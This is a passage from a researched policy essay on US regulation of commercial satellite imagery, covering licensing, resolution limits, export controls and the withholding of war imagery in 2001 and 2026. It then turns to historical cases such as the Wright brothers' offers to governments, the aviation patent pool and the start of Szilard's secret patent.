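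The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 returned Landsat to the government and dropped the equal-terms rule for private operators, though they still had to offer foreign governments the raw images of their own territory on reasonable terms. *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Industry* (O'Connell, Baker and colleagues, 2001), a RAND study for the Commerce Department, describes the change as an important incentive for companies to enter the field. In January 1993 the department issued the first licence under the Act, for a satellite with 3-metre resolution.

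Lockheed, a maker of military aircraft and satellites, soon applied to sell pictures with 1-metre resolution, and President Clinton responded in March 1994 with Presidential Decision Directive 23. Officials would judge each application separately and look favourably on satellites no better than those foreign sellers offered or planned to offer. The directive set no fixed limit on resolution. Vedda approves of this in *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing* (2017), a paper from the government-funded Aerospace Corporation, because the officials who drafted the directive expected the technology to keep changing. The directive restricted sales of whole satellites or their key components abroad more tightly, usually requiring an agreement between the two governments.

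The directive also gave the government shutter control. Each licence let the Secretary of Commerce limit the taking or selling of pictures "to the extent necessitated by the given situation" when the Secretary of Defense or State decided that security, foreign policy or international obligations were at risk. The companies saw this as unlimited power to interrupt their business. The Radio-Television News Directors Association called it a prior restraint because the government did not have to prove imminent harm.

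According to Vedda, the government had never invoked shutter control as of March 2017, so the power had not been tested in court. When the government wanted to control pictures of Afghanistan in 2001, it bought the exclusive rights to them instead.

The best defence of the licensing system is that it let the industry operate legally. Florini and Dehqanzada write that investors during the Cold War avoided technologies that might attract government scrutiny. After 1994 investors had published terms, though the shutter clause was vague. O'Connell and colleagues count 17 licences issued to nearly a dozen companies from 1993 to 2000, and say that the first ones for high-resolution satellites placed relatively few limits on performance. Lockheed got its licence in April 1994. Its first Ikonos satellite failed at launch in April 1999, but a second reached orbit that September and took pictures with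 a resolution of 0.82 metres, making it the first high-resolution commercial satellite.

### The half-metre limit

Officials were more cautious about the next satellites. From about 2000 the government limited general sales to a resolution of 0.5 metres. Kessler's *Leadership in the Remote Sensing Satellite Industry*, a consultant's study for the Commerce Department from about 2008, describes a further limit of 0.25 metres for pictures that companies could sell only to approved foreign governments. The State Department first had to obtain each government's promise not to pass the pictures on. For a time, companies also had to wait 24 hours before distributing their sharpest pictures.

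At first the limit did little harm to American companies, because foreign competitors could not yet match even the 0.5-metre resolution it allowed. It became a serious constraint when American satellites improved. In 2014 DigitalGlobe was about to launch WorldView-3, with a resolution of 0.31 metres. A. J. Clark, whose firm built software on Google's maps, complained in SpaceNews that the rule forced companies to degrade their pictures before selling them. By then farmers, insurers, mining companies and city planners used satellite pictures. Clark wrote that the satellite could detect an object as small as a shoebox, but the shoebox would fill only about one pixel, so a viewer could not tell what it was.

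In 2014 the US government agreed to let DigitalGlobe sell pictures as detailed as 0.25 metres, a level of detail it had previously reserved for approved governments. DigitalGlobe had asked for a change about a year earlier. The Senate Intelligence Committee supported relaxing the limit because it feared that foreign companies would soon sell sharper pictures.

The half-metre limit seems to have done what officials intended. Vedda lists 40 foreign satellites, launched or planned, with a resolution of 1 metre or better. None of the optical ones in orbit by early 2017 had a resolution finer than 0.5 metres. The French Pléiades Neo satellites, which reach 0.3 metres, entered service only in late 2021. So American rules probably kept sharper pictures from most foreign buyers until the government allowed their sale, about seven years before a French company could supply them.

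It is less clear that the limits protected anyone. *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007* (Thompson, 2007) describes the sort of danger that supporters of strict control had in mind. Iran might buy very detailed pictures of an American base in Qatar, pick out the command buildings and hit them with missiles carrying chemical weapons. But large buildings already show up at 1 metre resolution, and because they don't move, a buyer could use an old picture. Sharper pictures would help more in identifying particular aircraft, vehicles or weapons. The 24-hour delay was probably more useful against an enemy tracking troops, because troop positions go out of date quickly.

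Neither Kessler nor Vedda cites a case in which the limits thwarted an enemy. This is weak evidence against the limits, because the government would probably keep such a case secret and both writers were mainly concerned with the health of the industry.

### Pictures of Israel

One limit was meant to protect another country, Israel. In the mid-1990s an American company, Eyeglass International, planned to distribute its satellite pictures through a Saudi Arabian firm, and 64 senators wrote to the Commerce Secretary in protest. In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl–Bingaman amendment, which barred American companies from collecting or selling pictures of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Officials interpreted this as a resolution limit of 2 metres.

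An Israeli-American venture launched a satellite with a resolution of 1.8 metres in December 2000, and its successor reached 0.7 metres in 2006. Florini and Dehqanzada had already reported allegations that Israel was at least as interested in hampering American competitors as in protecting its security. The timing fits those allegations but does not prove them, because a government can sell pictures of other countries and still want to prevent the sale of detailed pictures of its own territory.

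In 2000 the Commerce Department promised to review the limit every year by checking whether sharper pictures were readily and consistently available from foreign companies in sufficient quantities. The limit stayed at 2 metres until 2020, when the government changed it to 0.4 metres. By then France had been operating satellites with a resolution of 0.7 metres for more than eight years, and South Korea had one with a resolution of about 0.55 metres. South Korean engineers process that satellite's pictures to reach 0.4 metres, the same resolution as the new limit.

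For much of the 2010s, a customer could probably buy a sharper picture of Israel from a foreign company than from an American one. The law required officials to follow the foreign market, but they had wide discretion to decide when a foreign picture was available enough to count.

### Satellites as munitions

The government also restricted exports of the satellites themselves. A law that took effect in 1999 treated essentially all of them as munitions, so the State Department licensed common civilian components the same way it licensed battlefield weapons.

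An allied government that wanted an American imaging satellite first had to sign an agreement with the United States, often accepting conditions such as shutter control. The manufacturer then had to apply for export licences, any of which officials could still refuse. Kessler found that foreign satellite makers often preferred a slightly inferior part from outside the United States. Surrey Satellite Technology, a British company, built small imaging satellites from ordinary commercial components, partly because specialised space parts were under strict export controls. Its satellites let many poorer countries take their own pictures at a resolution of 2 to 4 metres.

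Vedda argues that foreign systems multiplied partly because strict American controls prompted other countries to become independent of American suppliers. Executives at American companies made the same complaint to Kessler, who interviewed them under a promise of confidentiality. They knew firsthand about their lost sales, but they also had an interest in blaming the rules.

The dates suggest that the controls accelerated foreign competition but did not start it. France launched its first SPOT satellite in 1986, and the White House noted in 1994 that more countries were developing satellites. O'Connell and colleagues cite a market study that gave foreign systems about 70 per cent of worldwide sales of satellite pictures in 1998, the year before the munitions law took effect. Foreign governments also wanted prestige, advanced industries and independent intelligence, and were willing to pay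 for them. France had spent about $1.3 billion on SPOT by 1994, while the company selling the pictures earned less than $50 million a year on average.

Even without the munitions law, many of these countries would have built satellites. But they might have bought more American parts, and Washington would have had more influence over how they used them. The government finished a round of reforms to the rules in November 2014, but the industry wanted further reforms.

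### Radar

Most imaging satellites record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and clear skies. A radar satellite sends out its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. It can track ships, oil slicks and sea ice, and it is useful to armies because an enemy can't hide its movements by waiting for bad weather.

In 2002 the United States limited American commercial radar satellites to a resolution of 5 metres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*. Canada was already planning a satellite with a resolution of 3 metres. In 2007 Germany and Italy launched publicly funded radar satellites with a resolution of about 1 metre and sold the pictures commercially. Kessler could find no American company operating a radar satellite, and Vedda still found none competing in 2017. Vedda blames the regulations, which he calls an insurmountable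 barrier, but many of Kessler's interviewees considered them one reason among several.

O'Connell and colleagues warned in 2001 that the market for radar pictures was much less certain than the market for ordinary photographs. Foreign governments paid most of the cost of their radar satellites, so an American company without such help might have stayed out even if there had been no limit, though the limit did not encourage anyone to enter.

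The security argument for the radar limit was also weaker, because an American refusal could not keep the pictures off the market once allies were selling them. Some protection remained because Germany, Canada and Italy reviewed sensitive sales and cooperated closely with Washington. The United States now relied on its allies' controls, and its own controls applied to an American industry that barely existed.

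### What held American companies back

In its 1994 announcement, the White House forecast that the market for satellite pictures, including maps and data that used them, could reach $15 billion by 2000. In 2002 the Congressional Research Service put annual worldwide revenue at between $300 million and $2 billion, depending on what was counted, and no owner of a commercial imaging satellite was making a profit.

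The RAND study is the most careful attempt to separate the effect of regulation from other causes. O'Connell and colleagues interviewed senior managers, reviewed the rules and compared the risks that companies expected in 1994 with those they faced in 2001. The risk from regulation had fallen, while technical risk, market risk and the threat from foreign rivals had all risen. They concluded that government policy mattered but was not the main danger to the companies.

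Their evidence is persuasive for the early years. Of the first four American commercial imaging satellites launched from 1997 on, two failed at launch and one failed within days of reaching orbit. Aircraft could also take sharper pictures of the places most customers cared about, and aerial photography held about 90 per cent of the commercial market.

Licensing still caused trouble. One company reportedly waited almost 32 months for a change to its licence, and managers said that uncertainty over shutter control discouraged investors and foreign partners. When the government approved more advanced sensors, it often kept the most detailed pictures for itself. The Air Force paid for part of a sensor on the OrbView-4 satellite that would distinguish many narrow bands of colour, which can reveal the chemical composition of soil or plants. Government agencies would have received pictures at 8-metre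 resolution, and most other customers, including environmental researchers, at 24-metre resolution. The satellite failed to reach orbit in 2001, so this limit never took effect.

American rules on selling pictures were in some ways more liberal than foreign ones. Once the government had licensed a satellite, the company could sell most pictures without further permission, while France and Germany could review individual sales. Kessler nevertheless found that customers thought Washington was more likely than other governments to cut them off in a crisis. O'Connell and colleagues thought this reputation was probably misleading, because other governments would impose similar restrictions in a war. But customers still act on reputation when they choose a supplier, and foreign sellers could cite the published shutter clause.

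Thompson argues that officials and companies disagreed partly because neither knew enough about the technology, the law and the foreign market. The 1994 forecast fits this explanation. But better knowledge would not have removed the conflict, because the Defense Department wanted to hide American bases and the companies wanted to photograph them.

### Three tiers since 2020

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department agency that licenses imaging satellites, rewrote its rules in 2020. It had first proposed to sort satellites by the risk they posed. It also planned to add to the regulations some restrictions that only the government and licence holders had known about, according to Ground Based Space Matters' *NOAA’s Changes to its Remote Sensing Requirements* (2020), a blog post on space law. Companies objected that regulations change too slowly for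 this, and NOAA dropped the idea.

The final rule sorted satellites by whether customers could get similar raw data elsewhere. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023) gives the number of licences in each tier in mid-2023:

| Tier | Who else can supply similar data | Main restrictions | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign sellers | Few | 74 |
| 2 | Only other American licence holders | Shutter control | 1 |
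| 3 | Nobody | Shutter control, plus temporary conditions written for that satellite | 22 |

NOAA compares satellites by resolution, colour bands, how often they can return to a place and other features. It uses only publicly available information and counts foreign data only if they are actually for sale. For example, it did not count India's Cartosat-3, which takes pictures at 0.25 metres, because India tightly limited access to the pictures.

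A satellite loses most of its restrictions if a foreign company sells similar data, so foreign availability counts for more here than it did under the State Department's encryption controls. Officials also can't add new conditions after they issue a licence, according to the Commerce Department. But because the restrictions ease when rivals catch up, the most inventive American companies face the most restrictions.

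The temporary conditions last a year, and the Defense or State Department can get them extended to three years by showing a need. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or State can ask for more time, and must justify the request personally. The three years are meant to give the government time to protect itself in other ways. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a base can hide equipment before one passes or schedule sensitive work for when none is overhead. The Soviet Union used fake tanks and ships to mislead American spy satellites. These methods become harder as companies launch more satellites that pass more often and can take pictures at an angle.

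Officials tried to slow that change too. In 2021 NOAA kept a list of sensitive places, which industry sources put at 60 to 70, and limited how often they could be photographed by the American satellite fleets able to return to a place most often. To photograph a listed place more often than foreign companies could, a company had to give 48 hours' notice. It could then take pictures for at most 25 minutes in an hour, in no more than three one-hour periods over two days. An unnamed industry representative told Breaking Defense that the restriction was worse than the old rules. Another source said companies at least knew the conditions in advance, whereas in the past they might have waited more than a year for an answer. The restriction applied only to the listed places, and it addressed the strongest security concern, that frequent pictures would reveal changes in activity at secret sites.

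### What the government gave up in 2023

The first temporary conditions reached their three-year limit on 19 July 2023. NOAA removed 39 of them, including all those on X-band radar, the type that produces the most detailed commercial radar pictures. It also relaxed the limits on how often some satellites could revisit a place and on photographing objects in space. Companies could now use certain kinds of imaging over more than 99 per cent of the Earth's surface.

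The radar company Umbra told the trade publication Breaking Defense, for *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing*, that when the resolution was finer than 25 centimetres, it had been able to sell its complete radar data only to the US government. Scientists and other analysts could not get the data they needed, even when a picture was only slightly sharper than the limit. Umbra could reach 16 centimetres, and began advertising this in August 2023. By July the Finnish company ICEYE was offering radar data with a resolution of 5 centimetres along the satellite's path, though only 50 centimetres across it.

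American companies had therefore entered a market that Vedda had described six years earlier as closed to them. They did so under the temporary conditions, so a limit on image detail did not have to prevent an industry from forming if companies could expect the limit to end.

The Secretary of Defense asked to keep a small number of conditions and must renew the request every year. NOAA did not publish a list of what it kept or removed, so outsiders can't judge whether the remaining conditions are necessary. But the Defense Department could have asked to keep them all, so it had presumably either found other ways to protect itself or concluded that foreign satellites would soon make the ones it gave up useless.

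Licensing also became faster. NOAA's average time to issue a licence fell from 48 days in 2020 to 14 in 2023. In 2024 it issued 11 new licences, 10 of them within its 60-day deadline, but companies complained that they could not predict how long consultations before a formal application would take. The 60 days start only when NOAA accepts an application as complete, so the official figures leave out some of the wait. The 2020 rules were still in force in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*.

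## Why has Washington bought or requested silence instead of ordering it?

The US government has never formally used its power of shutter control over American imaging satellites. Instead, officials kept commercial pictures from the public during two wars by buying them in 2001 and asking companies to withhold them in 2026.

### Buying the pictures of Afghanistan

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, Ikonos, owned by the American company Space Imaging, was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at a resolution of 1 metre. A contract that took effect the same day gave the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, the Pentagon's mapping office, exclusive rights to the satellite's pictures of the region. The company agreed that it "will not sell, distribute, release, share or provide" them to anyone else, according to *Commercial Imagery Aids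 Afghanistan Operations*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The agency decided which pictures, if any, the public could see.

The price was low. AFCEA puts the contract at more than $1.9 million, while the newswire UPI (2001) put the first month's deal at more than $1 million. The agency paid $20 per square kilometre, with a minimum order of 10,000 square kilometres, which came to $200,000 and covered less than 2 per cent of Afghanistan. The agency refused to say what it had paid in total, but even several million dollars was very little next to the cost of a satellite.

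An order would probably have led to a lawsuit. Broadcasters had promised to challenge the first use of shutter control as a prior restraint, and UPI judged that the government would struggle to defend such a ban. A contract was much harder for them to challenge, because a company is normally free to sell all its output to one customer. Space Imaging had no reason to sue either. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that an order could have done the company severe financial harm, while the purchase protected its business.

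In Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*, Christopher Simpson of American University called the deal "preclusive buying". Governments had used the tactic in earlier wars, for example to keep tungsten from Nazi Germany. Reporters Without Borders called the deal disguised censorship. Space Imaging's Washington representative told the American press freedom group RCFP that it was "a sound business transaction".

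The armed forces did use the pictures. Pilots trained on simulated flights built from them, and the United States could share them with allies because they were unclassified. John Copple, Space Imaging's chief executive, said the company had started the talks and the two sides had been discussing a bulk discount since August. But none of this required shutting out other customers. The exclusive rights also covered pictures taken since 11 September, and the agency could have bought copies of those without stopping others from buying them.

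Simpson also cites Duncan Campbell's report in The Guardian that officials seem to have decided on the purchase on 10 October and then backdated it. News organisations had just tried to buy pictures of Daruta, where bombing had reportedly killed many civilians. Campbell's account and Copple's can both be true if the talks were at first about the amount of imagery and the exclusive clause was added late.

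According to FlightGlobal, the French government did give an order, forbidding Spot Image to sell any commercial pictures of Afghanistan, and became the only customer for them.

The American purchase worked because there was almost nobody else to buy from. Pictures from an Israeli-American satellite were coarser and went on sale about two weeks after they were taken. A second American company launched a sharper satellite on 18 October, but did not expect it to be ready until January. That month the Congressional Research Service predicted that exclusive contracts would become less effective as foreign satellites multiplied.

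### Asking for silence on Iran

By 2026 buying every image was no longer practical. The Californian company Planet Labs alone had more than 200 satellites and could photograph most of the Earth's land every day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and news organisations used Planet's pictures from the start. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes two early examples. CNN showed a smoking operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon gave details of the attack. Several outlets showed that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this.

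On 6 March Planet began delaying new pictures of the Gulf region by 96 hours. In a notice dated 9 March, it lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson said no government had required the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

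On 4 April Planet changed its explanation, telling customers that the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region voluntarily and indefinitely. The hold covered pictures taken since 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the war ended (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The company would still release individual pictures for urgent needs or in the public interest.

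Vantor (formerly Maxar), the other large American supplier, told Shakil that the government had not contacted it. The company applied a policy, which it said was years old, that lets it limit who can order new pictures or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces are operating. In March Vantor said it would not delay the pictures it gives journalists. By early April it was slowing the release of those of the Persian Gulf, according to Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026).

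Three industry sources told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged companies to restrict access. Their account is consistent with Planet's email but hard to reconcile with Vantor's statement, unless officials approached only some of the firms. If Washington had published an order, outsiders could have checked who received it and what it covered.

The end of the hold is just as hard to trace. On 5 July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had resumed supplying pictures of the Middle East. Four days later, *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a New York Times investigation, described continuing limits on detailed pictures of Iran and its neighbours. There were also gaps over an air base in California and over Djibouti, Cyprus and Crete. Reuters distributed a Planet picture of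 a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, but Planet may have released it as an exception.

By 30 November Planet was restricting satellite images of the Middle East at the US government's request, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). The limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. Abdel-Ghani notes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) that they covered places where American forces are not officially stationed.

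### The danger to American bases

Officials feared that Iran would use commercial pictures to aim at American forces. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, made this argument in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (Select Committee, 2026). In late February the Chinese company MizarVision began posting detailed pictures of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, with the types and positions of American aircraft marked, and it continued to post updates. On 27 March Iran struck the base, wounded at least twelve Americans, and hit refuelling planes and a radar plane of the types that MizarVision had marked.

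MizarVision does not disclose where it gets its pictures, and Planet said MizarVision was not a customer. Moolenaar suspected Airbus, the European aerospace company, which also sells satellite pictures. A simulation for the committee tracked four Airbus satellites over 48 hours and found two periods of about ten hours when at least one could have photographed the base. But those periods would cover most of the daylight, so the test could hardly have ruled Airbus out. The letter also cites a report that the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang supplies MizarVision.

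The letter does show that this kind of pressure can extend beyond American licensing law, which does not govern Airbus's European satellites. Moolenaar argued that Airbus, as a company with Pentagon contracts, "should follow suit" and limit its pictures voluntarily.

### What Iran could get elsewhere

Iran had other sources of satellite images. The Revolutionary Guards secretly acquired a Chinese-built satellite, TEE-01B, in late 2024 and used it to guide strikes in March, according to leaked Iranian military documents reported in The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). Beijing called the story untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. But on 8 May Washington imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* lists MizarVision for publishing its images and The Earth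 Eye, which built TEE-01B, for supplying images to Iran. Washington accused the third firm, Chang Guang, of photographing American and allied bases at Iran's request, according to JNS's *Trump admin sanctions three Chinese firms providing satellite imagery of US assets*.

Iran also published satellite pictures of more than a hundred of its own strikes. The Washington Post checked them against older Planet pictures and coarser European ones, and they appeared genuine. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company.

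This weakens the case for the limits but does not refute it. Planet began its delay a week into the war, so the lack of evidence may partly mean that the delay worked. Even though Iran has access to some satellites, daily pictures from 200 more would still be useful to it, especially for following aircraft that move. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies accepted the danger, but he told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and doubted that an indefinite hold did. Old pictures could still help an enemy find fixed equipment or check the damage from an earlier strike, but an indefinite hold needs a stronger reason than a short delay does.

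### What the limits hid

Critics suspected that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. Lair guessed that pictures of dead schoolgirls and American casualties had prompted the hold. Bill Greer, a former Maxar manager who co-founded a nonprofit satellite project, also doubted that the hold was meant only to protect troops. They were inferring a motive from the timing. The White House offices CJR asked did not respond.

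The loss of evidence is easier to establish. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because governments' accounts are still in dispute then. Even the original 96-hour delay was longer. The researcher Ollie Ballinger, who built a tool in 2023 to track destruction in Gaza, relied on free European pictures to find damage and detailed American ones to examine it. According to Abdel-Ghani, the limits make it harder to tell what kind of building a strike destroyed and what weapon was used. They also hamper independent monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme.

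Journalists found partial substitutes, buying detailed pictures from Airbus, often for a few hundred dollars each, and using free radar data to map damage. The Post's reporters, working largely from Iran's pictures, counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. The hold did not keep the damage secret, but it made American reporters rely mostly on an enemy government's pictures to find it.

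Business may follow the journalists abroad. Kevin O'Connell, lead author of the 2001 RAND study of the industry, said that China could easily supply pictures of the same places, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), a Russian-language report. Greer's group wants to build its satellite outside American jurisdiction. Foreign governments had already shown more interest in having their own systems after Washington temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to American-bought pictures in 2025.

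### Why companies say yes

The American government is the commercial satellite imagery industry's largest customer. Defence and intelligence agencies provide as much as 59 per cent of some operators' revenue, according to Рудич. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, reportedly spends about $400 million a year on commercial images and related studies. Ballinger said in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) that this gives any official pressure "a lot of weight".

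The companies had recently been reminded of this. When the White House proposed cutting the National Reconnaissance Office's budget for commercial imagery in 2025, Planet, Maxar, BlackSky and others wrote to Congress to object (Breaking Defense, *Commercial ISR satellite operators petition Congress to reverse NRO cuts*, 2025). The House Intelligence Committee then passed a bill to restore the money (Breaking Defense, *House intel committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys*, 2025). Officials did not need to threaten the same companies when they asked them for a favour less than a year later.

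Dependence may not be the whole explanation. Planet and Maxar also limited pictures of Gaza in 2023, and in 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to restrict pictures of its territory. Ukraine was not their main customer, so companies sometimes hold pictures back because they don't want to help kill people. Outsiders can't tell whether a company agrees with a request or is afraid to refuse it, and the same problem arises with "voluntary" limits on AI releases.

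A request avoids the legal risks and limits of an order. CJR thinks a shutter-control order would be largely safe from a First Amendment challenge because it would bind a satellite operator, not a news publisher, but the Congressional Research Service expected a court fight. If the government lost in court, it could lose the power altogether. The 2020 rules also require limits to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, so an indefinite hold on a whole region would have been hard to justify. And by mid-2023 most licences were in the tier without shutter control, so an order might not have reached many of the satellites.

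These limits don't apply to a request. A newspaper could still sue on the ground that the request was really a threat, but it would have to prove the pressure without a public written record. The government also pays nothing directly for a request. When it bought silence in 2001, it at least had to find the money and sign a contract renewed monthly, so someone had to decide each month whether silence was still worth buying.

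By November 2026 the House Intelligence Committee wanted a more formal arrangement and had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the satellite industry, above all the companies that regularly supply the government. If the plan wrote limits on images into those companies' contracts, officials could enforce them without invoking shutter control. Planet and Vantor could refuse the limits only by giving up their largest customer, but Congress, and perhaps a court, could examine the written terms.

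## What happened when states declined to take control?

In 1905 the Wright brothers offered to sell the US government a monopoly on the aeroplane, and it declined. Early state control can be judged fairly only against cases like this, because a restriction that looks harmful may still be better than doing nothing. In 1935 the British War Office saw no reason to keep Leo Szilard's patent on a nuclear chain reaction secret, though the Admiralty later kept it secret. In 1939 and 1940 the American government let physicists decide whether to publish research on fission, the splitting of uranium atoms.

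### The Wright brothers' offers

In January 1905 Wilbur and Orville Wright wrote to their congressman that they had made 105 flights the year before, the longest covering about three miles. They suggested that the Army could use aeroplanes for scouting and carrying messages, and offered to sell the government either finished machines or all their knowledge and a licence to use their patents. The letter went to the Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification. The board replied that it did not pay for experiments in flight and would consider a machine only once it worked, according to Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers*, a sympathetic biography that prints the correspondence.

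The Wrights had not asked for money for experiments. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1905), a letter to an engineer who advised the brothers, Wilbur called the board's reply a "flat turndown". But the board had some reason to be wary. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane* (2004), the War Department had already spent $50,000 on an airplane by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. The airplane crashed in 1903, and Congress was looking into the matter.

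The Wright brothers tried again in October 1905. They proposed that the Army pay only after a trial flight of at least 25 miles, and they asked whether it wished "to reserve a monopoly on the use of the invention". The board answered that it would not set any requirements until somebody produced a machine that could fly horizontally with an operator aboard, although the Wrights had flown 24 miles that autumn.

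The Wright brothers had also made their claims hard to believe. As the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* explains, they refused to fly for any government before it signed a contract, because a demonstration would have revealed their design. They offered photographs and witnesses instead, and a buyer would have owed nothing if the machine failed. Other governments weren't persuaded either. A French syndicate paid a $5,000 deposit towards a price of $200,000, but French officials lost interest when a crisis with Germany over Morocco passed. The brothers asked Britain for $100,000 for one machine and another $100,000 for the data to build more, but Britain gave up in December 1906 and relied on its own research.

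A government that bought the Wrights' aeroplane would probably have wanted secrecy. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1905), Chanute predicted that the British would insist on "absolute secrecy" and forbid the brothers to take out patents. Wilbur was still considering a sale "as a strict secret" when he wrote to Chanute on 8 December. Any government that had met the Wrights' price could therefore have hidden the aeroplane from its rivals, at least for a time. Instead, their American patent came out in 1906, and they flew in public in 1908.

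The US Army changed its mind in 1907, after President Theodore Roosevelt took an interest and a young officer, Frank Lahm, wrote to the Chief Signal Officer, James Allen. Allen doubted that an airman could drop a bomb within half a mile of a target. But the Army advertised for a machine that could carry two people and stay up for an hour, and the Wright brothers bid $25,000. A crash during the trials in September 1908 killed a passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The Army extended the trials and accepted its first aeroplane on 2 August 1909.

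### American military aviation in 1917

The Army bought few aeroplanes after that. By August 1914 it had obtained 30, lost or scrapped 21 of them and sent one to the Smithsonian, according to the US Air Force's *The Aviation Section*, a collection of official documents. That year the Chief Signal Officer asked for $1 million for aviation and got $250,000. Henry Breckinridge, the Assistant Secretary of War, had told Congress in 1913 that Americans were the pioneers of flight but had "lagged behind other nations" because they felt secure. He thought 99 per cent of the aeroplane's value in the immediate future would lie in gathering and sending information. Captain Paul Beck, a pilot who had experimented with dropping weights from the air, told the same committee that aeroplanes could also attack.

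When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Army's air arm had fewer than 250 aeroplanes, none fit for more than training (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Over There*). Only 26 of its 131 officers were fully trained (Hunt, 2021). The Navy had 54 aircraft (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Test of Strength*). Congress voted $640 million for aviation that July, and in August the government arranged for France to supply 5,000 aircraft (American Battle Monuments Commission, *Remembering World War I*, 2017). The historian Tom Crouch writes that every American airman flew a European design in combat, except for naval airmen in Curtiss flying boats (quoted in Conversable Economist, *After the Wright Brothers, Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market*, 2015).

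The Army's refusal of the Wright brothers' offer in 1905 explains little of why the United States fell behind Europe in military aviation. The Army had a working aeroplane by 1909 but spent very little on aviation for the next five years, while European governments spent a good deal. If it had bought a monopoly in 1905 and still spent so little, it would have barely used the technology. Secrecy might have slowed the Europeans, who had never seen tight, controlled turns until Wilbur Wright made them in France in August 1908. But French aviators were already making short flights by then, and Wilbur had put the brothers' lead at about five years, which would have run out before the First World War began.

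### The patent fights and the pool

Lawsuits may have held American aviation back too, though historians disagree about how much. The Wrights kept an aeroplane level by twisting its wings, and their patent claimed any method of moving the wings' outer edges in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, a rival builder, used hinged flaps, now called ailerons. The Wrights sued him in 1909 and won on appeal in January 1914, according to ABA Journal's *Wright brothers awarded patent on flying machine*.

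Curtiss then altered his controls slightly, which forced the Wright company to start a new case, as Bittlingmayer (1988) recounts in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*. Orville sold the company, and its successor, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 for each aeroplane that other firms built. Bittlingmayer writes that some manufacturers hesitated to accept government contracts because they feared being sued.

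In January 1917 the Secretaries of War and the Navy asked for a settlement of the dispute over aircraft patents. Wright-Martin held out for large royalties until Congress passed a law allowing compulsory purchase of the patents. In July the manufacturers formed an association whose members could all use one another's aircraft patents. Each member paid $200 for every aeroplane it built. At first $135 of that went to Wright-Martin and $40 to Curtiss, and the association kept the rest. Each company's payments would stop once it had received $2 million or its patent had expired, and both eventually collected the full $2 million. The government had overridden the owners of radio patents. Aircraft makers signed an agreement, though under threat of compulsory purchase. Critics attacked the arrangement as an "air trust", according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. It lasted until 1975,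 when the members gave it up to settle an antitrust case.

Katznelson and Howells argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015) that patents had not blocked anybody, and that officials invented the problem so that the government, the main buyer of aeroplanes, could pay less for the inventions in them. They point out in a summary for Oxford University Press, *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (2014), that the Wrights never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing. They also say that the patent pool cut the Wright royalty to 1 per cent, although Congress had treated 5 per cent as fair for a patent owned by an enemy. *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015), published by Patent Progress, a website that takes the opposite side in patent policy, disputes one of their main claims.

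Crouch too finds little solid evidence that the lawsuits did serious harm. The Army's small orders better explain the state of the industry in 1917, since it obtained 30 aeroplanes in five years and so gave manufacturers little reason to expand. Katznelson and Howells also suspect that the pool discouraged invention, because patenting fell and sales hardly grew in the following decade. But the end of wartime orders would have had much the same effect.

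### Szilard's secret patent

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, began to think about a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles released by one atomic nucleus would set off reactions in others. He applied for a British patent in June 1934, mainly to control how other people used the idea, and asked the government to keep it secret. He warned officials that it might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

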